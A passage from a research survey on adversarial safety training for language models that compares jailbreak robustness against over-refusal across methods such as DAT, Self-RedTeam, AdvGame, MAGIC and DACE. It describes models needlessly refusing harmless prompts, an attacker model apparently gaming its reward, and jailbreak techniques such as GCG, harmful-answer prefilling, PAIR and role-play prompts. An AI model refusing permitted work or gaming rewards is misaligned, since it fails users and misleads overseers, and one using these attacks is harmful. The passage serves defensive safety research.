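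On Llama 3 8B, latent training combined with embedding attacks cut the success rate of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer from 48.8% to 6.8%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and compliance with harmless requests fell only from 100% to 99.8%. However, GPT-4 wrote those requests for the study, and the test counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Other tests found much lower compliance.

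### Covering more kinds of prompt

A model that resists optimized attacks may still answer a harmful request that has been translated or put in the past tense. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that the training prompts cover too little of ordinary language. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to generate prompts that could have led to a given harmful answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviors, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model. They then trained on these prompts with embedding attacks added, using toward and away terms and a KL term on UltraChat.

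They compared DAT with several earlier methods, including a version of MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025), which combines discrete text attacks with continuous perturbations. The table gives the results on Llama 3 8B. The second column is the share of 100 harmful behaviors for which at least one attack succeeded.

| Training | Behaviors broken | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
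| CAT | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| MixAT with GCG | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| DAT | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

DAT was much more robust than CAT, latent training and MixAT, but all four lost about 20 points of XSTest compliance. Covering more kinds of attack therefore made the model safer without adding more refusals than the other methods did. The result was less clear on Qwen 2.5 14B, where attacks succeeded on 18% of behaviors after DAT and 93% after CAT, but compliance was also lower after DAT, at 46.4% versus 54.4%. MixAT did worse than DAT on both measures there.

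MMLU scores hardly changed under any of these methods, so MMLU is a poor test for over-refusal. The KL term on UltraChat probably fails to prevent over-refusal for a similar reason. It preserves behavior on everyday conversations, and few of those resemble XSTest's questions about killing processes.

### The collapse in a latent-trained model

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used latent adversarial training as a baseline for their own method, which trains attacker and defender together. They reported a much larger loss from latent adversarial training, with XSTest compliance falling from 92.4% to 0.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

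The results suggest that latent training does reduce compliance, but the near-total collapse on Llama 3.1 probably depends on how that model was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues developed the method on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, tested the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released and found 52.8% compliance, compared with 80.0% for the original. Hu and colleagues measured a fall of 22 points for the same model. Both losses are serious but much smaller than the one on Llama 3.1.

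Liu and colleagues suggest that latent training is sensitive to a model's architecture and to details such as which layers the adversary perturbs. Architecture probably doesn't explain the Llama result, because Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 8B have nearly the same design. The training settings are a more likely cause, but confirming that would require repeating the training on Llama 3.1 with different settings.

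The collapsed Llama model still answered 82.4% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, down from 98.4%. Latent training uses plain harmful requests, which are more like XSTest's short questions than like long role-play prompts. The model may have learned to refuse short requests with alarming words, although its score on a general instruction-following test also fell by more than half.

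### Learning to recover from an unsafe start

A model trained to open with a refusal may fail to refuse or respond coherently if an attack makes it skip that opening. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this by forcing models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. After eight such tokens, a Qwen model trained with DAT no longer refused directly. Most of its replies stopped early or repeated the same tokens, and a few were harmful.

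Their method, published in October 2026, trains the model on its own unsafe replies. The model being trained, called the student, answers an attacked prompt. A frozen copy, called the teacher, sees the original request without the attack and predicts what should come next at every point in the student's reply. The student learns to match those predictions, so it gets a lesson in stopping partway through a harmful answer. For a student reply $y$ to an attacked prompt $\tilde x$, and a student reply $z$ to a benign prompt $b$, the loss is roughly

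$$\underset{t}{\operatorname{avg}}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\right)+\lambda_b\,\underset{t}{\operatorname{avg}}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid b,z_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid b,z_{<t})\right).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$, and $\theta_0$ is the teacher. The first average covers only replies that an automatic judge classifies as harmful. The second, called the benign anchor, keeps the student close to the teacher on ordinary prompts.

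Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that the student's chance of recovering from an unsafe opening differs from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the expected total divergence over the rest of the reply. If $K$ is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. But an average divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2.56 over 256 tokens, which puts the bound above 100 points, too loose to be useful. Matching the teacher also helps only if the teacher is good at recovering.

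Tested against the same attacks, the method was much more robust than DAT on both models, but its effect on refusals differed:

| Model | Training | Behaviors broken | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | None | 100% | 84.0% |
| | DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| | Self-distillation | 14% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 100% | 80.0% |
| | DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| | Self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% |

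The Llama figure of 8% is somewhat optimistic, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues chose the most robust of the versions they had fully tested, and later versions had 14% and 16% of behaviors broken. The advantage in recovery also appeared only on Qwen. After an eight-token harmful opening, both Llama models gave a harmful answer 9% of the time, and the DAT model explicitly refused more often.

The self-distilled Qwen model refused 68% of safe XSTest prompts that use a word with two meanings, compared with 8% for the original. Many of its refusals were indirect. For example, it told one user that terminating a Python process was inappropriate, then gave the commands to do it.

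The benign anchor made a large difference in an experiment on Llama 3 8B. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained the model for one round with and without the anchor, using either self-distillation or ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

| One round of training | Behaviors broken | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, with anchor | 98% | 75.6% | 63.9% |
| Self-distillation, no anchor | 1% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
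| Fine-tuning, with anchor | 51% | 40.4% | 63.9% |
| Fine-tuning, no anchor | 4% | 1.2% | 63.5% |

Without the anchor, both methods produced a model that resisted nearly every attack because it refused nearly everything. A missing or overly weak benign term could therefore also explain the latent-trained Llama's 0.4%. But an anchor doesn't guarantee a useful model. After three rounds of fine-tuning with one, attacks succeeded on only 2% of behaviors, but XSTest compliance was 3.6%.

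### Training on the hardest prompts

A trainer can also choose attacks by testing them on the model first. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, took 5,000 existing jailbreak prompts and sampled 64 replies to each from Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They kept the prompts that produced harmful replies only some of the time, about 2,400 for each model. They then fine-tuned each model on either the half that succeeded most often or a random half, using one of the model's own safe replies as the target. Some versions alternated these prompts with harmless ones written in the style of a jailbreak. Each table cell gives the 8B result, then the 3B result.

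| Training prompts | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% / 20.1% | 22.4% / 14.3% | 4.5% / 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% / 1.1% | 83.8% / 90.0% | 32.0% / 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% / 0.9% | 78.6% / 91.4% | 35.7% / 43.5% |
| Hardest half + harmless | 5.1% / 3.4% | 49.0% / 66.2% | 14.3% / 19.0% |
| Random half + harmless | 7.9% / 6.8% | 30.0% / 52.4% | 16.7% / 13.7% |

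Adding harmless prompts affected refusals much more than choosing the hardest attacks did. When training included harmless prompts, using the hardest half of the attacks reduced successful jailbreaks by about 3 points more than using a random half, but it increased refusals of jailbreak-style prompts by 19 points on the larger model and 14 on the smaller one. By the break-even rule, that is worthwhile only if more than 80% to 87% of jailbreak-style prompts are harmful. If a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold falls to between 29% and 40%, which some services might exceed.

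Even with harmless prompts in the training data, both models refused more than they had before training. Gupta and colleagues used only about 1,200 harmless prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale*, which nearly eliminated refusals of this kind, used about 65 times as many. The amount of harmless data may explain part of the difference, though the studies also used different models.

### Timing, dose and order

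The amount of adversarial pressure matters, but more of it doesn't always cause more refusals. Hu and colleagues increased the number of different prompts for each harmful behavior from 1 to 16. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of their strongest attack fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed around 40%. The effectiveness of the prompts mattered too. At equal compliance, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behavior resisted that attack 78% of the time, compared with 39% for a model trained on the 16 least effective.

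Repeated rounds of training against new attacks had a different effect. Akhondzadeh and colleagues built a new pool of successful attacks before each round, so the pool shrank as the model became harder to break. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Round | Attacks in the pool | Behaviors broken after training | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,453 | 93% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 115 | 34% | 60.0% |
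| 5 | 88 | 23% | 56.8% |
| 7 | 13 | 8% | 44.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 16% | 44.4% |

The model's compliance fell by 13 points between rounds 1 and 3 and by another 13 between rounds 5 and 7, but the share of broken behaviors fell by 59 points in the first period and only 15 in the second. By then the pool held a few dozen attacks at most, so a small amount of adversarial training can still add many refusals. Neither measure improved in the last three rounds.

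Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that they would need a comparison with a fixed pool of attacks to tell whether renewing the attacks caused these gains. R2D2 also renews its attacks, but Lan and colleagues followed a single run with constant loss weights, so their results can't separate the effect of timing from that of the total amount of training.

The evidence on order is even weaker. Gupta and colleagues presented the hardest half from hardest to easiest and the random half in random order, so the difference in results could come from the choice of prompts, their order or both. Training another model on the hardest half in random order could separate the two effects.

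None of these experiments compares two schedules with the same total pressure, a comparison Ayabe and colleagues made with simulated robots. The same test on a language model would use identical attacks and harmless prompts in every run and vary only the timing of the attacks. Researchers would then have to test each finished model with new attacks computed against it.

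## Does an attacker that learns alongside the model give a better balance?

In co-training, an attacker model and the model it attacks, the defender, learn at the same time and adapt to each other. A fixed set of jailbreaks goes out of date as the defender improves, but a learning attacker can keep finding new ones. The trainer can also reward the attacker for provoking needless refusals, so that training exposes over-caution as well as vulnerability to jailbreaks. As with regret-based adversaries, this discourages over-caution through the attacker's reward rather than by limiting the attacker's strength.

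Models trained alongside a learning attacker resist jailbreaks much better than the models they started from, and most still answer nearly all harmless prompts. But experiments that isolate the effect of the attacker's learning have produced conflicting results on whether it improves the balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the method that Liu and colleagues compared with latent adversarial training, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. Each round starts from a seed prompt, a plain request that is either harmful or harmless. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful seed to get past the defender's safeguards, or rewrites a harmless seed to look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten prompt. In each role it reasons before it writes, and the other role never sees that reasoning.

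The 26,000 seed prompts come from WildJailbreak, and half are harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind and the defender gets the rest unchanged, so the defender sees equal numbers of plain harmful, rewritten harmful, plain harmless and rewritten harmless prompts.

A classifier called WildGuard judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains $h$ for a harmless reply and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $r$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses $r$ for the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of the total. With $h$ and $r$ both set to 1 for illustration, the rewards are:

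| Prompt | Defender's reply | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Replies safely without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Answers | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a harmful seed is a request for a program that deletes government files. The attacker might present it as coming from a records office that is testing its backups. If the defender refuses, it gets a reward of 2 and the attacker gets −2. If the defender writes the program, the rewards are reversed.

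A matching harmless seed asks for a program that reads public government files. The attacker might add talk of secrecy and surveillance while still asking only for public files. If the defender writes the program, it gets 2 points and the attacker gets −2. If it refuses, both get 0, so the attacker does 2 points better by provoking a refusal.

The attacker could cheat by turning the harmless seed into a request for classified files, which the defender should refuse. The attacker therefore gets an extra reward when the rewritten prompt stays harmful or harmless, as its seed was, and a penalty when it doesn't. Both roles also get a small reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer.

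The reward table implies a threshold for refusing. Suppose the defender thinks a prompt has a probability $q$ of being harmful, and that its only options are to refuse or to comply fully. Refusing has an expected reward of $h+(2q-1)r$, and complying has one of $(1-2q)(h+r)$. Refusing is better when

$$q>\frac{r}{h+2r}.$$

When the rewards $h$ and $r$ are equal, the defender should refuse once the chance of harm, $q$, exceeds one in three. If $h$ is five times $r$, the threshold falls to one in seven. If $r$ is zero, the threshold is zero and refusing everything is optimal, as it is in any training that never penalizes needless refusals. Half the training prompts are harmful, so a model may overestimate $q$ in a service where few prompts are harmful.

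### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its policy. The proof uses a simplified reward of −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal, and up to 1 for a safe and useful reply. At equilibrium, the defender's reward is at least 0 for every possible prompt.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker could always send that prompt and reduce the defender's reward to −1, so the defender's equilibrium reward would be at most −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, and at an equilibrium it can't gain by changing its policy.

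The theorem doesn't rule out over-refusal. Suppose there are only two prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The defender earns 0 for refusing either prompt, −1 for complying with the harmful one, and 1 for answering the harmless one. If the attacker always sends the harmful prompt, a defender that refuses everything can't improve. The attacker can't improve either, because the defender earns 0 on both prompts. Refusing everything is therefore an equilibrium, and so is refusing only the harmful prompt. In practice, Self-RedTeam avoids the equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything because the trainer, not the attacker, decides how many seeds are harmless.

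In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender must give its best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. In the two-prompt example, only the defender that answers the harmless prompt qualifies. They also prove that every reply such a defender might give is safe, while in their reading the earlier theorem guarantees safety only on average.

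Both theorems describe where training would end if it reached equilibrium, which it hasn't in practice. After self-play, jailbreaks from WildJailbreak still succeeded 37.2% of the time on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

### How much the attacker adds

Liu and colleagues also trained defenders without an attacker, using the same rewards on plain seed prompts. The table below compares defenders trained with and without an attacker, both of which also had supervised training on the original model's answers to harmless prompts. The last column applies the break-even rule.

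| Model | Jailbreaks that succeed: plain seeds → self-play | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered | Harmful share above which self-play pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 65.5% → 53.9% | 98.5% → 96.6% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.6% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 50.5% → 37.2% | 98.8% → 96.9% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% → 21.4% | 94.1% → 93.6% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 43.2% → 24.0% | 89.4% → 80.6% | 31% |

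Self-play made every model more robust and slightly less willing to answer harmless prompts. Defenders trained without an attacker had the same harmless seeds and the same reward for answering them, and they refused less than the self-play models, so co-training can't be what keeps refusals low here. The harmless seeds and that reward are more likely causes, which fits the large effect of harmless prompts in *WildTeaming at Scale*. Removing each in turn from Self-RedTeam would test this.

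The comparison also doesn't show how much the attacker's learning matters. The control group trained on no rewritten prompts, and self-play produced 50% more training examples. An attacker that rewrote prompts but never learned might have provided much of the benefit.

The gain in robustness is clearest on tests that resemble the training data. The jailbreaks in the table come from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. On DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks that tell the model to ignore its rules, the results for self-play and plain seeds differed by no more than a percentage point on four of the five models.

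Training the attacker and defender together through self-play did make the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, it used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, often asking for material for a disinformation campaign whatever the seed was about. The self-play attacker used no single tactic in more than 30% of its attacks.

### Answering more prompts, but less well

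Refusal rates did not reflect a large loss of quality on ordinary prompts. Self-play without the supervised data raised the 14B model's XSTest compliance from 95.6% to 97.1%, but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 36.9% to 21.0%. In AlpacaEval 2, another model compares the model's answers with those of a strong reference model.

Adding the supervised data restored the win rate to 38.1%, but the share of successful jailbreaks rose from 27.2% to 37.2%. The original drop in win rate seems to have come from teaching the defender the reasoning format, and probably not from the attacker. The win rate fell just as far, to 22.5%, in the version trained on plain seeds, while self-play without the private reasoning kept it at 37.7%.

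On Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the reasoning caused a different problem. The model answered only 52.8% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 85.2% with reasoning, although jailbreaks succeeded less often (2.4% of the time, compared with 14.0%). Both versions trained with harmless seeds and the refusal reward, so those two training measures don't guarantee a low refusal rate.

Private reasoning alone accounts for 32 of the 41 points by which compliance recovered, from 52.8% to 93.6%. Liu and colleagues credit it with the full gain, but the version that reached 93.6% also had the supervised data. The low compliance would not have shown up on XSTest, where the model without reasoning answered 98.5% of the safe prompts.

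Wen and colleagues found the opposite effect on Qwen 2.5 7B, where requiring the defender to reason in a set format lowered XSTest compliance from 94.5% to 70.0%. The effect of reasoning on needless refusals therefore seems to depend on the model and on how the trainer introduces the reasoning.

### Separate models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender, and training one set of parameters towards opposite goals may make it worse at both roles. Their method, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender that share no parameters.

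They also change the attacker's reward. If the attacker simply receives the negative of the defender's reward, it does well by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good way to decline. AdvGame instead gives the attacker the defender's goal for the other kind of prompt:

| Seed | Defender rewarded for | Attacker rewarded when the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Steering away from the request | Complies |
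| Harmless | Complying | Steers away from the request |

The rewards no longer sum to zero. Gibberish earns both players low rewards, so the attacker gains only by making the defender mistake one kind of prompt for the other.

For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts, and a judge discards any that change the seed's meaning. The defender writes two replies to each remaining prompt, and the judge picks the better one. For a prompt $x$ with better reply $y_w$ and worse reply $y_l$, the defender's loss is

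$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]}\right),\qquad g(y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the defender, $p_{\theta_0}$ is the model before training, and $g(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made the reply $y$. The loss falls as the defender favors the better reply more than the original model did, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the defender close to the original model. The attacker has the same kind of loss, but the judge compares its two prompts by the replies they received.

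The judge picks the better of two replies, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each one. They also generate the training replies from a running average of recent versions of each model, so that neither model adapts too strongly to the other's latest change.

They tested AdvGame against the original models and Self-RedTeam, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered | XSTest compliance |
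|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 69.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| | AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 58.6% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| | AdvGame | 6.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% |

On Qwen, AdvGame was far more robust than Self-RedTeam but complied with harmless jailbreak-style prompts 4 points less often. By the break-even rule, AdvGame is the better choice if more than about 11% of jailbreak-style prompts are harmful. On Llama, AdvGame complied with the harmless prompts 29 points less often than the original model, and it is the better choice of the two if more than 36% of jailbreak-style prompts are harmful.

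AdvGame's robustness on Qwen also held up against new attacks. PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its prompt after each reply, succeeded on 7.2% of harmful requests after AdvGame training and 37.2% after Self-RedTeam. The exception was GCG, which succeeded on 25.3% after AdvGame and 23.4% after Self-RedTeam, probably because GCG's prompts are unreadable and AdvGame's attacker writes only readable ones.

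Paulus and colleagues think Llama refused more because its attacker was weaker. If an attacker seldom finds harmless prompts that the defender will refuse, the defender gets little practice at answering them. The same Llama model answered 88.0% of XSTest's prompts, up from 84.4%, so it apparently learned to distrust elaborate, jailbreak-like requests rather than alarming words.

The attacker's ability probably explains only part of the difference. With a squared loss instead of the one above, the Llama defender answered 78.8% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts at the same robustness. With numerical scores and a different reinforcement learning method, it answered only 45.6%. The two base models were also trained with different judges. Adding more harmless jailbreak-style prompts to the training data might help, but Paulus and colleagues left them out to study the two players on their own.

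### Freezing the attacker

A better test of co-training is to freeze the attacker, so that it still rewrites prompts but doesn't learn. When Paulus and colleagues did this on Qwen, jailbreaks from WildJailbreak succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the full method. On HarmBench's adversarial prompts, the rates were closer, at 5.1% and 4.7%.

Other design choices mattered more. Having the judge score each reply separately instead of comparing two raised the WildJailbreak figure to 30.8%. Generating replies from the current models instead of the running average raised it to 49.5%. The ablation leaves out compliance with harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how any of these choices affected the balance.

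Wen and colleagues do report compliance in MAGIC's ablation. They use rewards like Self-RedTeam's, but they train the attacker and defender as separate models, freezing each while the other learns. Before this starts, they teach the attacker to rewrite prompts with 20 known strategies, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks.

| Method and model | Control | Jailbreaks that succeed: control → co-trained | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered |
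|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen 2.5 14B | Plain seeds, no attacker | 50.5% → 37.2% | 98.8% → 96.9% |
| AdvGame, Qwen 2.5 7B | Frozen attacker | 16.6% → 8.5% | – |
| MAGIC, Qwen 2.5 7B | Frozen attacker | 12.7% → 19.8% | 91.6% → 96.8% |

Co-training had the opposite effect in MAGIC to the one it had in Self-RedTeam. The co-trained defender was less robust than one trained against a frozen attacker, but it refused less. It also had higher XSTest compliance (94.5% compared with 81.2%) and a higher AlpacaEval win rate (33.2% compared with 23.5%). On jailbreak-style prompts, training against the frozen attacker gives the better result only if more than about 42% of the prompts are harmful.

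A learning attacker may reduce refusals by searching for harmless prompts that the current defender refuses, which gives the defender practice on those mistakes. A frozen attacker can't adapt as the mistakes change. However, there is direct evidence that MAGIC's attacker got weaker during training. The reduced pressure on the defender may be why it refused less, and would also explain its lower robustness.

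### When the attacker stops being useful

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways co-training can go wrong. An attacker may settle on a few strategies that work, so the defender trains on a narrow range of attacks. The defender may also lose its resistance to old attacks once the attacker stops using them.

MAGIC's attacker was tested on four models that it had not trained against, using 600 harmful requests. An untrained attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time on average. MAGIC's attacker reached 43.9% after 150 training steps but only 14.3% after 300, which is worse than the untrained attacker.

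Yu and colleagues call this strategy collapse and define it using a grid of 120 combinations, made from 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. An attacker has collapsed if the entropy of its attacks, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the grid, falls below a chosen fraction of the maximum. Late in training, MAGIC's attacks covered 45.8% of the combinations, compared with 88.3% for DACE's, but the entropy of MAGIC's attacks was 71% of the maximum, compared with 72% for DACE's. By this measure the two attackers were almost equally varied, so a narrow range of strategies doesn't fully explain why MAGIC's attacker became so weak.

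The reward may be part of the explanation. Wen and colleagues base the refusal reward on whether the original seed was harmful, and they don't reward the attacker for preserving the seed's meaning. With $h$ and $r$ again set to 1, the attacker gets −2 if the defender refuses its harmful prompt, but 0 if it rewrites the seed into something harmless and the defender answers. Once the defender resists most real attacks, the attacker therefore scores higher by writing harmless prompts. Measuring how many of the attacker's prompts were still harmful late in training would show whether this happened.

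DACE's attacker kept improving, succeeding 63.5% of the time after 150 steps and 67.7% after 300. It gets a bonus for using neglected combinations of harm and style. The bonus is the increase in entropy from an attack divided by the largest increase possible at that point, and it stays between 0 and 1 throughout training. A failed attack earns only half the bonus. In DACE's formulas, the refusal reward also depends on the rewritten prompt instead of the seed, which would remove the incentive to stop attacking.

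### Remembering old attacks

Yu and colleagues measure forgetting between training steps $t_0$ and $t$ as

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\left[\text{ASR}_t(x)-\text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks that succeeded at step $t_0$ and $\text{ASR}_t(x)$ is the success rate of attack $x$ at step $t$. This can miss real forgetting. Suppose an attack succeeds every time at step 100, never at step 200 and 80% of the time at step 300. The defender has forgotten most of what it learned, but comparing steps 100 and 300 shows an improvement of 20 points. Comparing steps 200 and 300 leaves the attack out, because it never succeeded at step 200.

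To prevent forgetting, DACE mixes old attacks into the defender's training, much as Cai and colleagues mixed weaker attacks into each batch for image classifiers. It stores each successful attack with a count of later successes $s$ and failures $f$, and estimates how dangerous the attack still is:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new attack starts with one success and no failures, which gives it an estimated success rate of 0.67. An attack with eight successes and two failures has a higher and more certain estimate of 0.75. For each attack, the trainer draws a random number from a distribution that reflects the estimate and its uncertainty, then replays the attacks with the highest draws. The new attack sometimes outranks the proven one, so the trainer also tests attacks with uncertain estimates.

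Each round also shrinks both counts by 10%, because old results are less informative about the current defender. The trainer drops an attack only when its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts total more than two. One lucky refusal would lower the new attack's estimate to about 0.5, so it would stay in the pool.

This pressure schedule adjusts to the defender one attack at a time. It may also reduce over-refusal, because Yu and colleagues count a refused harmless prompt as a successful attack. If the pool stores those prompts too, the defender keeps practicing on requests it has needlessly refused.

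The replay and the bonus for variety address different problems. Removing the replay made attacks stored early in training succeed 3.4 times as often as with the full method, although the attacker still covered 99.1% of the grid. Removing the bonus reduced coverage to 34.7%, but the defender resisted old attacks about as well as with the full method.

| Model | Method | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered | XSTest compliance |
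|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| | DACE | 6.8% | 99.4% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | MAGIC | 7.6% | 94.4% | 88.8% |
| | DACE | 7.5% | 98.8% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MAGIC | 14.7% | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| | DACE | 11.8% | 96.0% | 89.4% |

On the larger Qwen model, DACE was as robust as MAGIC and refused less. On the smaller one, it was much more robust, with about the same XSTest compliance. On Llama, it was slightly more robust and refused slightly more. This is the best evidence so far that the design of the co-training can improve the balance between robustness and compliance, rather than improve one at the expense of the other. However, the same classifier, Qwen3Guard, supplied the training rewards and judged these results. DACE was still more robust when GPT-4o was the judge. New PAIR attacks on the smaller Qwen model succeeded 17.8% of the time against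 DACE and 25.3% against MAGIC.

All of these methods leave the model vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages. X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan such attacks and gets ten tries at each harmful request. It succeeded on 94.9% of requests against the original Qwen 2.5 7B, 89.9% after training with Self-RedTeam, 85.4% after MAGIC and 79.1% after DACE.

### The same method with different scores

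Three research teams tested Self-RedTeam on Qwen 2.5 7B and got noticeably different results. Liu and colleagues used WildGuard for most of their tests, Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, and Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o. Each cell shows the original model's score, then its score after Self-RedTeam.

| Test | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest compliance | 94.8% → 96.0% | 94.0% → 90.4% | 82.4% → 82.8% |
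| Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered | 99.2% → 97.9% | 99.2% → 98.0% | 100.0% → 98.4% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 86.4% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 44.2% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
| DAN attacks that succeed | 39.0% → 22.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% | 36.3% → 36.3% |

After Self-RedTeam training, XSTest compliance is 96.0%, 90.4% or 82.8%, depending on the paper. Most of the gap between the highest and lowest scores was there before training, since the original model's scores differ by 12 points, so comparing final scores would exaggerate any problem with refusals. The change from the original model is more informative. Of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the trained model answers three more than the original in one paper, nine fewer in another and one more in the third. None of these changes is strong evidence that Self-RedTeam affected how often the model refuses such prompts.

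The results for DAN are harder to reconcile. Liu and colleagues found that training cut successful attacks by more than 40%, while the other two teams found almost no change. All three found that training greatly reduced successful attacks from WildJailbreak, which supports the suspicion that the method helps most against attacks like those used in training.

Differences between the judges explain only part of the disagreement, because the test procedures also differed. Paulus and colleagues told GPT-4o to assess harmfulness rather than refusal, and the two assessments can differ when a model gives a vague or partial answer. Liu and colleagues let the model reason first, then passed only the first 512 tokens of its answer to the classifier. A model trained to reason in a set format may also behave differently when tested in the ordinary chat format, much as R2D2's refusals depended on the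 chat template.

Paulus and colleagues used the published Self-RedTeam model for Qwen but trained their own for Llama 3.1 8B with the public code. Their Llama model answered 72.8% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while Liu and colleagues reported 93.6%. The difference could come from the training run, the judge or the test procedure. Scoring both models' replies with both judges would show how much of it comes from the judge.

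Copying results from one paper into another can hide these differences. Wen and colleagues measured the original Llama's compliance on XSTest at 90.8%, but took Self-RedTeam's 94.9% from Liu and colleagues' paper. The difference is 4.1 points, but Liu and colleagues had measured the original Llama at 92.4%, so the gain under their own procedure was 2.5 points. Yu and colleagues reuse the 90.8% and 94.9% figures in their comparison with DACE.

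## Can safety training reward safe answers instead of refusals?

If training counts every refusal under attack as a success, the model can learn to refuse everything. Most of the methods described so far keep that definition of success and protect ordinary performance with harmless prompts or a benign loss term. A trainer can also keep the adversarial pressure high and change what counts as success, for example by rewarding the most useful reply that is still safe.

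### Scoring the reply instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. The paper begins with a failure of o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. When asked for the current, wiring and resistance needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, o3 gave full calculations if the request read like a technical exercise, but refused if the same request began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". A user with bad intentions could therefore get the calculations by sounding technical, while a fireworks technician could be refused because of clumsy wording.

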